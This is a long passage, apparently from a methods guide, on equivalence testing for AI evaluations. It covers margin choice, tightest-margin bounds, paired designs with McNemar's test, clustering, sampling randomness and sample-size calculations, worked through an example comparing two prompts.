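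For replications, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed setting the margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The organic food replication used this rule to set its margin of 0.384, or 0.48 standard deviations. The original study reported an effect of 0.81 standard deviations. As Lakens explains, passing at this margin shows that any effect is too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably. Such an effect could still be large enough to matter.

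Another way to choose the margin is to use null comparisons, which compare independent runs of the same condition. If two runs of prompt A routinely differ by a point, a user who already accepts that variation may not object to a change of the same size. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applies this reasoning to models that label data alongside people. It sets the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variability among human annotators, on the grounds that people already tolerate that much disagreement. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses a margin of 0.03 on a correlation, which is twice a tolerance of 0.015 estimated from data.

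This method's weakness is that noisier measurements produce wider margins. With 200 questions instead of 2,000, chance differences between runs are about three times as large, so the evaluator would get a margin about three times as wide by testing less. The identical runs described earlier differed by 0.02 to 6 points. A margin of 0.02 points is much stricter than most users need, and a margin of 6 could hide a serious loss. A real loss also doesn't average out over many uses, as random variation tends to.

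Null comparisons are better suited to checking whether a change exceeds the noise. Liu and colleagues use one this way. They treat a one-place shift in the ranking as noise because rerunning their reference simulator with a new random seed produced a shift of that size. However, a single rerun is weak evidence, because another might have moved a chatbot more than one place.

### Margins based on the budget

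When nothing else suggests a margin, Lakens recommends the smallest effect the researchers have the resources to test for. With 100 people in each of two groups, an equivalence test has 80% power at a margin of 0.414 standard deviations if the true difference is zero. Lakens argues that researchers who will collect no more data than this have, in effect, revealed which differences they consider worth studying. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) applies a formal version of this rule to comparisons of whole distributions, setting the margin at the smallest effect the test can detect with a chosen power.

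The rule is arguably circular, because it uses the amount of data to set the margin, when the margin should determine how much data the evaluator needs. For the two prompts, 80% power requires a margin of about 2.93 standard errors, which is 2.0 points with 2,000 questions. If the prompts disagreed at the same rate in smaller evaluations, the rule would give a margin of about 6.4 points with 200 questions and 20 points with 20. All three evaluations would have roughly the same chance of concluding that the score is unchanged, although a 20-point loss would ruin most applications.

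Lakens's defence is that a very wide margin exposes a weak study, since readers can see that it rules out only enormous effects. He also describes the lack of agreed margins in psychology as a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers have little reason to decide which effects matter until they start using equivalence tests. But a wide margin exposes a weak study only if readers see the margin and understand where it came from. With 200 questions, an evaluator can honestly report "we could rule out a loss of 6.4 points", but not "accuracy was unchanged". A tighter margin requires more runs, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) finds that halving the margin roughly quadruples the number required.

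### Raw and standardised margins

A raw margin uses the metric's own units, such as points of accuracy. A standardised margin divides the difference by a standard deviation, which lets researchers compare results measured on different scales. Researchers may be tempted to use a standardised margin for ratings, because few people know whether a quarter of a point on a five-point scale matters.

However, the same standardised margin allows a larger raw change when the data are noisier. In the worked example, the prompts disagree on 9.5% of questions and the per-question differences have a standard deviation of about 31 points, so a margin of 0.065 standard deviations is 2 points. If the prompts disagreed on 38% of questions, the standard deviation would double, and the same margin would allow a loss of 4 points, which would harm users twice as much. Lakens notes that two studies with identical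 raw differences and confidence intervals can therefore get different verdicts, and recommends raw margins where that is undesirable.

The evaluator also has to say which standard deviation the margin refers to. The scores under prompt A, each either right or wrong, have a standard deviation of about 44 points. A margin of 0.05 standard deviations is therefore 2.2 points if the evaluator uses the standard deviation of these scores, but 1.5 points if the evaluator uses that of the per-question differences. At 95% accuracy, the standard deviation of the scores is 22 points, so the same margin is 1.1 points.

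Some researchers use standard deviations to choose a margin and then state it in raw units. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares two models that adjust sound from spoken or written requests. It cites a common rule that half a standard deviation is a meaningful difference, which would be 0.44 on its five-point rating scale, but adopts a stricter margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229, so the result passes but would have failed with a margin of 0.2. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. A margin fixed in raw units doesn't widen when the data are noisier, so noise makes the test harder to pass.

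### Margins in recent AI papers

Some papers give no reason for their margin. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) compares ways of dividing work among AI models. Its protocol fixed a 10-point margin for success rate, but the paper notes that no rationale based on deployment costs or power is available. In one comparison over 40 tasks, the estimated loss was exactly 10 points, giving a p-value of 0.5. The table lists the margins discussed here and their basis.

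| Paper | Margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* | 3 on a 100-point scale | About 0.2 standard deviations, and below annotator disagreement |
| *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* | 0.25 on a 5-point scale | Stricter than half a standard deviation |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 5 points | Small beside the 30 to 48 points between groups of models |
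| *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* | 0.03 in correlation | Twice an empirical tolerance |
| *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* | A fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of human variability | Disagreement that people already tolerate |
| *The Deterministic Horizon* | 5 points | Equal to the paper's threshold for an effect |
| *PRISM* | 7 points | A reviewer's suggestion after the results |
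| *The Organization of Inference* | 10 points | No reason given |

None of these margins is based on the harm a wrong decision would do. The translation study also reports alternative margins of 5 and 7 points, and the study of response drift reports 3 and 7. Only the tighter alternative is a demanding check, because a result that passes at one margin must also pass at any wider one.

### Reporting the tightest margin that passes

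An evaluator can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which the test would pass. For the two prompts, that margin is 1.63 points. Two recent studies take this approach but interpret the figure differently.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. They tested whether giving the old and new versions the same background facts would narrow the gap between their scores. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations, and the data ruled out effects of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang call such figures "exclusion bounds" and do not claim equivalence, because the bounds come from the data and not from a prior judgement about how large an effect matters. In another test, with only 33 proposals, the estimate was −0.082 and the bound was 0.427. They call that result inconclusive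 because the bound is larger than any margin they could defend.

They add that their bounds do not limit how much small effects could accumulate over repeated rounds. A fixed margin does not limit this either. Five successive updates, each scoring within 2 points of the last, could together lower the score by almost 10 points, so a developer should also compare each new version with the original.

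*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the tightest margin its data support, so that the researcher doesn't choose the margin. The study altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. It measured the probability that a model's report gives more sign of a change in an altered run than in an unaltered one, so 50% is chance. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, this probability was about 50.07%. At the 5% level, the data exclude an advantage over chance of 0.11 percentage points or more, but not one of 0.10. At a much stricter level, they exclude an advantage of 0.15 points or more.

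Ferrara then concludes that the advantage is too small to be of practical use, because no monitoring scheme could act on such a weak signal. This conclusion relies on a margin that Ferrara never states. The omission matters little here, because almost any plausible threshold for usefulness would be far above 0.15 points. If the bound had been 3 points, readers would have needed to know the threshold.

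The bound also covers only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change would have moved another measure of the models' performance from 0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift about 32 times the original estimate. An evaluator should therefore fix both the scoring rules and the margin in advance.

### A proposal to replace the fixed margin

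Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that the tightest margin should be the main result. This margin is an upper bound on the true difference that holds with 95% probability over repeated studies, so people can use it to limit the loss from a decision. Suppose the loss never falls as the true difference grows. The actual loss can then exceed the loss calculated at the bound only if the true difference is at least as large as the bound, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds for any such decision, including one made after seeing the data.

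For the developer who loses $5,000 a month per point, a bound of 1.63 points limits the monthly cost of prompt B to about $8,200, which is less than the $10,000 saving. A second developer, who loses $8,000 per point, can calculate a limit of about $13,000 and keep prompt A. If the report stated only that the prompts are "equivalent within 2 points", the second developer could conclude only that the cost is below $16,000.

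Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed-margin test is enough when the consequences depend only on whether the difference crosses a particular threshold, as under a contract that penalizes a drop of more than 2 points. They think such cases are rare, because people would not find margins so hard to choose if their decisions depended on a single value.

Westlake effectively proposed reporting this kind of bound in 1976, but later authors treated it as an informal aid. Campbell and Gustafson objected that a test is guaranteed to pass when its margin is taken from the data. Ng argued that a repeat of the same experiment would pass at that margin only half the time, since the new estimate is as likely to be worse as better. Koobs and Koning reply that these objections judge the bound as though it were a test. They prefer to compare methods by the guarantees given to decision makers, and the 95%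 guarantee on the bound is as formal as the 5% error rate of a test.

Their argument is convincing for published scores, which many people use for different purposes. But to claim that accuracy is "unchanged", someone has to judge that 1.63 points is small, and a developer who wants to release the model has a motive to judge generously. Setting the margin in advance guards against that bias, and the developer can publish the bound alongside the verdict with no extra work.

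The simple bound is valid only if the evaluator also fixes the error rate in advance. Someone who picks the most convenient error rate after looking at several bounds, such as Ferrara's, loses the guarantee. Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values, measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most one when the null hypothesis is true, so that under the null an e-value reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. For each error rate α, the bound is the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 1/α. Readers can choose from the resulting curve of bounds after seeing it, and the true error rate divided by the stated one will still average at most one.

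Being free to choose the error rate afterwards widens the bounds. Applying the formula to the two prompts, with "no difference" as the alternative hypothesis, gives bounds of 1.84 points at an error rate of 10%, 2.07 at 5% and 2.49 at 1%. The ordinary bound at 5% is 1.63, so an evaluator who wanted this freedom could no longer claim equivalence within 2 points at the 5% level.

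## Why does running the same items under both conditions raise power?

The two prompts in the worked example passed the equivalence test partly because the model answered the same 2,000 questions under both, which reduced the standard error of the difference to 0.689 points. If the evaluator had drawn a separate set of 2,000 questions for each prompt and obtained the same two accuracies, the standard error would have been 1.391 points and the test would have failed, even though the model would have produced the same number of answers.

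In a paired design, every item runs under both conditions and the analysis uses the per-item differences. Miller (2024), the usual starting point for this subject in AI evaluation, describes the gain in precision as "free", since scores on the same questions tend to be correlated even between unrelated models.

### The variance of a paired difference

Some questions are harder than others, and a sample with many hard ones lowers the score under either prompt. With separate samples, one prompt may get the harder set, so part of the difference in scores comes from the questions. With a shared sample, the hard questions lower both scores, and their effect mostly cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other.

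For the scores *X*<sub>A</sub> and *X*<sub>B</sub> on one item,

Var(*X*<sub>B</sub> − *X*<sub>A</sub>) = Var(*X*<sub>A</sub>) + Var(*X*<sub>B</sub>) − 2 Cov(*X*<sub>A</sub>, *X*<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together from item to item, and is zero for separate samples. Dividing the variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error.

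For right-or-wrong scores, the variance under each prompt is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. This is 0.1924 for A and 0.1948 for B. The covariance is the share of questions answered correctly under both prompts minus the product of the two accuracies, or 0.69 − 0.74 × 0.735 = 0.1461. The correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to have a maximum of 1, is about 0.75. With separate samples, the variance of the difference in scores would be the sum of the two variances, 0.3872. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance, which leaves 0.0950, about a quarter as much. An evaluator using separate samples would need about 8,150 questions for each prompt to match the paired design's precision.

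With the larger standard error, the 90% interval runs from −2.79 to +1.79 points instead of −1.63 to +0.63, so it no longer fits inside the 2-point margin. The lower test gives a statistic of 1.08 and a p-value of 0.14.

There is a simpler way to get the paired variance. The per-item difference is −1 on the 100 questions that the model gets right only under A, +1 on the 90 that it gets right only under B, and 0 on the other 1,810. Its square is therefore 1 wherever the prompts disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the discordance rate, the share of items that the model gets right under one condition and wrong under the other. (Some papers call this churn or flips.) A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so, as Kübler and colleagues also derive,

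variance of the difference = discordance rate − (difference in accuracy)²

For the two prompts, this is 0.095 − 0.005² = 0.094975. The second term is tiny when the accuracies are close, so questions on which the prompts agree add almost no noise, and the standard error is roughly √(discordance rate / number of items).

### How much pairing saves

When two conditions have similar accuracy, an unpaired design needs about 1/(1 − correlation) times as many items as a paired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this factor using a public leaderboard's question-by-question results for five open models on four benchmarks. Across the 40 pairwise comparisons, an unpaired difference test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

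Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar figure in a much larger set of comparisons, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many evaluations, the variance of the paired difference was close to the variance of a single model's score, which is about half the variance of the difference when the models are run on separate samples.

The gain from pairing is a factor of four for the two prompts. It should be larger when an evaluator compares a model with a slightly altered version of itself, because the two versions usually succeed on the same questions. Kübler and colleagues take an accuracy of 50% and a discordance rate of 10% as typical for compressed models. At those values, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large, which is equivalent to discarding four fifths of the data.

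The adjustment for pairing is easy to get wrong. Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, for which a paired difference test needs 1,028 questions to have 80% power. If the sample size calculated for separate samples accounts for the noise in both scores, multiplying it by one minus the correlation gives nearly the same answer (1,471 × 0.70 = 1,030). A formula that accounts for the noise in only one score gives 736 instead of 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives 515, about half the number needed.

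Kotawala attributes the lower figure to a textbook formula and two popular tools, G\*Power and R's pwr package. However, pwr's function for two equal groups uses the formula that gives 1,471. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations contain the error. An evaluator can avoid this error by calculating the variance of the per-item differences directly.

### McNemar's test and its one-sided form

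If the two prompts are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's test, which gave a p-value of 0.47, checks whether a split of 100 to 90 is too uneven for equal odds.

Kübler and colleagues adapted the test to detect harm from compression. They calculate the share of disagreements on which the original model was right and the compressed one wrong. The p-value is the exact probability of a share at least that large if each model is equally likely to be the one that is right. For the two prompts, the share is 100 out of 190, or 52.6%, and the p-value is about 0.26. The test is one-sided, so it is more sensitive to losses but cannot detect gains.

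They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 items from six benchmarks. The table gives four of their comparisons with the original setup and 90% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Change to the model or its setup | Discordance rate | Change in accuracy (points) | One-sided p-value for a loss | 90% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 | −0.02 to +0.30 | Yes |
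| 8-bit model | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.27 to +0.35 | Yes |
| 8-bit working memory | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 | −1.10 to −0.48 | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | Below 0.00001 | −2.09 to −1.37 | Not shown |

The test showed a clear loss with 8-bit working memory, though smaller than 2 points. If Kübler and colleagues had treated the two runs as independent, the standard error would have been 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and an ordinary two-sided test would not have detected the loss (p ≈ 0.07).

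The 8-bit model disagreed with the original almost as often as the version with 8-bit working memory did, but its disagreements were evenly split. The discordance rate alone therefore cannot show whether a model has become less accurate.

Kübler and colleagues write that the 8-bit model "has no accuracy concerns at all". Their standard error can establish this because it rules out a loss of more than about 0.27 points, which a p-value of 0.60 cannot do. To claim that a score is unchanged, an evaluator therefore needs to run TOST alongside McNemar's test.

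McNemar's test cannot serve both purposes because it uses only the items on which the conditions disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, states that the other items carry no information about which method is better, so the effective sample size is the number of disagreements. In one of its comparisons, two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions; one was correct on 18 of these and the other on 17.

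Items on which the two conditions agree count as evidence in an equivalence test, although McNemar's test ignores them. If the conditions disagree on 20 items, ten in each direction, McNemar's test gives the same result whether the evaluation has 100 items or 2,000. But the standard error of the score difference is 4.5 percentage points with 100 items and 0.22 points with 2,000, so only the larger evaluation shows equivalence within 2 points.

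This also complicates Kübler and colleagues' recommendation to save money by removing items that are unlikely to change. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama ten times on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Removing such questions almost halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the disagreements between the original model and the 4-bit version. The difference test loses little power, but removing these items makes every difference in points larger. If the evaluator in the worked example removed 1,000 questions on which the prompts agree, the half-point fall would become a 1-point fall, and the margin would have to double to 4 points to represent the same loss on the full set.

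Adding up the disagreements from several benchmarks can also hide a loss on one of them. A version of the same Llama model with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, with a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it failed 17 questions that the original got right and got right only 4 that the original failed. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the benchmark with the most significant drop, correcting for having picked it out. This test gave a p-value of 0.014.

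### Intervals and tests when few items disagree

Approximate methods can be badly wrong when there are only a few disagreements. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects AI email assistants, made 114 comparisons on one dataset. The median comparison had 18 disagreements, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. The study uses the exact McNemar test there instead of the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed items.

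When two conditions disagree on only a few items, all in the same direction, the bootstrap gives a p-value that is too small. For example, if they disagree this way on 5 of 500 items, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.06. The bootstrap gives about 0.01, because nearly all of its samples include at least one of the five items and so show a difference in the same direction.

The exact test errs in the other direction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) concludes that it is too conservative, and that the ordinary approximation and a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, are both better. The choice of test can decide whether a borderline result is significant at the 0.05 level. In Kotawala's data, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 0.049 with the approximation but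 0.054 with the exact test.

For equivalence, the more serious problem is that the simple standard error is zero if the conditions never disagree. A model that answers all 50 questions correctly under both prompts would then pass at any margin. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method avoids this by calculating a separate interval for each accuracy, with a formula that still gives a sensible width at 0% or 100%. It then combines the two intervals using the correlation between the scores. With 50 correct answers under each prompt, its 90% interval extends about 5 points either side of zero. For the worked example, it runs from −1.64 to +0.64 points, almost the same as the simple interval.

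Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, combine paired tests with equivalence testing. They gave ten models research questions about fictional worlds and varied the starting conditions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They report a difference only if Newcombe's 95% interval excludes zero and the exact McNemar test is significant after correction for multiple tests. They declare equivalence only if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero, a margin they fixed before the main runs. Claude Sonnet 5 was 2 points more accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer, and its interval for the loss ran from −5.05 to +1.00. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero but extends 0.05 points beyond the equivalence margin.

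Newcombe published two intervals known as "method 10", one for paired samples and one for independent samples, so researchers should check which one their software provides. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) used the independent version to compare human and AI judges of the same audio clips. It found significant differences in 7 of 48 comparisons, each with at most eight clips. Only two of these were still significant under the exact McNemar test.

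### When the pairs have little in common

Pairing helps only if the scores within a pair are correlated. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) is a useful test of this because it reports paired and unpaired equivalence tests on much the same data. Two language models wrote maths questions modelled on about 1,000 from the SAT, a US university entrance exam. Two AI judges then rated the original and new questions on 24 criteria. A criterion counted as equivalent if all three sets of questions had average ratings within 0.2 standard deviations of each other.

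In the paired analysis, 12 criteria were equivalent according to one judge and 11 according to the other, compared with 11 and 9 in the unpaired analysis. Pairing seems to have helped slightly, but each new question shared only a topic, skill and difficulty level with its original. That is a much weaker match than using the same question under both conditions.

The few extra passes probably came from a wider margin. Many of the standardised differences are about 1.4 times larger in the unpaired analysis, as expected if the paired ratings were almost uncorrelated and An divided the paired differences by their standard deviation. For uncorrelated ratings, that standard deviation is √2 times that of the ratings. A paired margin of 0.2 would then allow a difference of 0.28 standard deviations of the ratings. For example, one judge's ratings for clarity passed the paired test but would have failed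 with the unpaired margin.

Some researchers match items across conditions but analyse them as independent samples. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, uses McNemar's test to compare two ways of scoring the same dialogues. But it uses an independent-samples TOST to test equivalence between tutoring conditions, each covering five models and 106 scenarios. In one comparison, the difference was 1.5 points and the 90% interval ran from −2.5 to +5.6, so the test did not show equivalence at a margin of 5 points. If scores on matching scenarios had a correlation of 0.5, a paired interval would run from about −1.3 to +4.4, and the test would show equivalence.

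Outsiders often cannot run a paired test because developers publish only overall scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had only overall scores for nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of about 14,000 questions. An unpaired test found no significant difference in three of the eight pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. Chandrahas expects a paired test would have left fewer pairs unresolved, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

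Overall scores only loosely limit the paired standard error. In the worked example, accuracies of 74.0% and 73.5% are compatible with any discordance rate from 0.5% to 52.5%, and so with a standard error from 0.16 to 1.62 points. A developer who wants others to be able to check a claim of equivalence should publish each item's score, or at least the number of disagreements in each direction.

### Paraphrases, shared passages and subject groups

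The standard error of 0.689 points assumes that the 2,000 questions are independent. Suppose that they are really 200 questions with ten paraphrases each. If prompt B causes the model to misread one paraphrase, it may well misread the other nine, so the ten differences carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Such a group of items is a cluster. The design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is roughly

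1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the average number of items per cluster and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar the differences within a cluster are. With ten paraphrases and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the standard error rises to 1.15 points. The 90% interval then runs from −2.40 to +1.40, so the prompts no longer pass at 2 points. Any ICC above about 0.08 would be enough to make them fail.

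An evaluator can calculate the clustered standard error directly from the data. In Miller's formula, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference on item *i* and *d̄* is the average difference:

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ<sub>clusters</sub> ( Σ<sub>items in cluster</sub> (*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*) )² )

The inner sum adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction accumulate and raise the standard error, while unrelated ones partly cancel. A cluster bootstrap, such as the one in Chandrahas's software, is another option that resamples whole clusters instead of single items. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters to be reliable.

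Miller found that accounting for clustering greatly increased the standard errors of single models' scores. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The effect on a paired difference may be smaller, because a difficult passage lowers both scores and so cancels out. The size of the effect depends on whether the change between conditions is concentrated in certain clusters.

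Kotawala measured the effect of clustering on comparisons between the ten best models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. Kotawala calls a gap between two models unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were unresolved when the analysis treated questions as independent, and six were unresolved when it allowed for clustering.

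The typical intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.001, but each subject had about 859 questions, so the variance nearly doubled. The gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models was concentrated in certain subjects. Its ICC of 0.036 raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. When random groups replaced the subjects, the number of unresolved gaps fell back to four, so the increase came from the subjects.

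An evaluator needs to correct for clustering by subject only if the claim extends to subjects that the benchmark does not cover. If the claim is only that performance is unchanged on these 14 subjects, in these proportions, the evaluator does not need to treat them as a sample, and clustering by subject would overstate the uncertainty. The case for correcting is clearer with paraphrases, because evaluators rarely care only about the particular questions they chose to paraphrase.

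### Randomness between runs

Sharing the questions does not remove the randomness in the model's answers. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right under either prompt, its two answers will disagree half the time even if the wording has no effect. Repeated sampling reduces this noise. If the model answers each question *K* times under each prompt and the evaluator averages the scores for each question, the variance of the difference is

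(ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K* + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*) / *n*

Here σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the average variances of repeated answers to the same question, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true change in the model's chance of success. Only the variance from repeated answers shrinks as *K* grows. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the standard error from 4.7 to 2.7 points, but no number of repeats could bring it below 2.4.

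Repeats are most useful when the conditions are equivalent. If a new wording leaves the model's chance of success unchanged on every question, ω² is zero, and collecting five answers to each question reduces the standard error as much as using five times as many questions. In the worked example, the standard error would fall from 0.689 to 0.31 points. If randomness accounted for only half the variance, it would fall to 0.53. An evaluator can estimate the random share by running prompt A twice. If the two runs disagree on almost as many questions as A and B do (9.5%), most of the disagreement between A and B is random. The evaluator must average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because treating all 10,000 answers as independent would understate it.

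Wang found that in paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so pairing and repeated sampling work well together. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the standard error for a typical pair of models is about 6 points with neither technique, 4 with either alone, and 1 to 2 with both. Wang also used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same model. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs. With pairing, they differed by 1.7 standard errors, and by 3.5 when Wang also averaged the scores over five consecutive saved versions from each run.

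Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between zero and one across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes either zero or one. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated sampling cannot reduce it. The change can also alter the score. If the chances are instead spread evenly between one third and one, expected accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

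Evaluators can also pair the randomness in the models' outputs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) run the models under comparison with the same seed, so that they use the same random numbers to choose their words. Each model's expected accuracy stays the same, but similar models tend to make the same lucky or unlucky choices, so they disagree less often. On three benchmarks, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

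Their proofs cover only simple cases, such as one-word answers from sufficiently similar models, but they expect the method to help with compressed versions of the same model. The method requires control over how the models draw random numbers, and the models must share a vocabulary. The benefit may also fade in long answers, because once two texts diverge, the same random numbers no longer lead to the same words.

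## How many items does an equivalence claim need?

An evaluator can calculate how many items are needed before running the full evaluation. The calculation uses the margin, an estimate of how often the two conditions will disagree, and the desired power, which is the probability of declaring equivalence when it is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. For the two prompts in the worked example, that requires 2,034 questions, slightly more than the 2,000 the evaluator used.

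### The power of TOST

TOST declares equivalence when the observed difference *d* lies at least 1.645 standard errors inside both ends of the margin, which means between −(Δ − 1.645 SE) and +(Δ − 1.645 SE). Over repeated evaluations, *d* varies around the true difference δ in a roughly normal distribution whose standard deviation is the standard error. The power is the share of that distribution that falls inside the range:

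power = Φ((Δ − δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((Δ + δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The two Φ terms are the probabilities that the upper and the lower test reject. As long as the range exists, at least one of the tests always rejects, so adding the two probabilities and subtracting one gives the probability that both do. If the true difference is zero, the two terms are equal, and the formula becomes

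power = 2Φ(Δ/SE − 1.645) − 1

With 2,000 questions, the margin is 2.90 standard errors, Φ(1.26) is about 0.896, and so the power is 79%. When the margin is narrower than 1.645 standard errors, the formula gives a negative number and the power is effectively zero. For the two prompts, this happens with fewer than about 640 questions.

### Why the formula uses half of beta

Statisticians write β for the probability of missing a real effect, so 80% power means a β of 20%. Setting the power above to 1 − β and rearranging, as *Some theory on equivalence trials* does line by line, gives

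Δ/SE = *z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β/2</sub>

where *z*<sub>α</sub> is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. In a paired design, the squared standard error is the variance of the per-item differences, σ<sub>d</sub>², divided by the number of items, so

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β/2</sub>)² σ<sub>d</sub>² / Δ²

Lakens gives the equivalent formula for two separate groups.

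The formula halves β because the test can fail in either direction. If the prompts are truly equal, an unlucky sample is equally likely to make B look too much worse or too much better. To keep the total chance of missing equivalence to at most 20%, the evaluator can allow only 10% in each direction, so each one-sided test needs 90% power.

If the true difference is zero, the variance of the per-question differences equals the discordance rate, 0.095 for the two prompts. The values of *z* are 1.645 for an α of 5% and 1.282 for half of β:

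*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.095 / 0.02² ≈ 2,034

With separate samples, the variance would be 0.387, and the evaluator would need about 8,300 questions for each prompt. The paired design would need about 2,570 questions in total for 90% power instead of 80%.

These figures assume the standard error is known. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives an exact calculation that accounts for estimating it, but this requires numerical integration. The difference is negligible with thousands of items and small even with dozens. In Lakens's table for separate groups, both methods give 1,713 people per group at a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. At a margin of 0.8, the approximate method gives 27 and the exact method gives 28.

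### The cost of a small true difference

The margin is squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the number of items needed. A small true difference between conditions can raise the number even more. The table gives the number of paired questions, rounded to the nearest ten, needed for 80% power at the discordance rate of the worked example.

| Margin | No true difference | True difference of 0.5 points | True difference of 1 point |
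|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,140 | 23,490 | Impossible |
| 2 points | 2,030 | 2,650 | 5,870 |
| 3 points | 900 | 1,010 | 1,470 |

If prompt B truly lowers accuracy by half a point, the evaluator still wants to declare equivalence within 2 points, but the true difference is only 1.5 points from the nearer margin, so the power with 2,000 questions falls from 79% to 68%. If the margin is 1 point and the true loss is also 1 point, no number of questions can give the test 80% power, because a loss that large does not count as equivalence.

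No simple formula covers every non-zero difference. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, recommend trying different sample sizes until the power reaches the target. A good shortcut works when the true difference is well away from zero. Nearly all the failures then happen at the nearer end of the margin, so the evaluator can assign all of β to that end. The evaluator replaces *z*<sub>β/2</sub> with *z*<sub>β</sub>, which is 0.842 for 80% power, and replaces the margin with the distance from the true difference to the margin's nearer end. For a half-point loss and a 2-point margin, this gives about 2,610 questions, close to the correct 2,650.

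In one example, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* compares two ways of training an image model, with an equivalence margin of 0.01 on a measure of how well the model recognises unfamiliar images. Proving equivalence with 80% power would take about 12 training runs per method if the methods were identical, but about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056.

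A non-inferiority test needs fewer items than an equivalence test because it checks only one limit. Its formula uses *z*<sub>β</sub>, which gives 1,469 questions for the two prompts if they are truly equal. If prompt B is really half a point better, the number drops to about 940, because the true difference is then further from that limit. An equivalence test would need 2,650 questions whether prompt B is half a point better or half a point worse.

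### An error in published planning tables

Singh's tables list how many questions developers of compressed models need on each of 11 benchmarks, using discordance rates from a survey of public results. These counts are meant to give an equivalence test 80% power when the true difference is zero, but they are too low because Singh calculates them with *z*<sub>β</sub> instead of *z*<sub>β/2</sub>.

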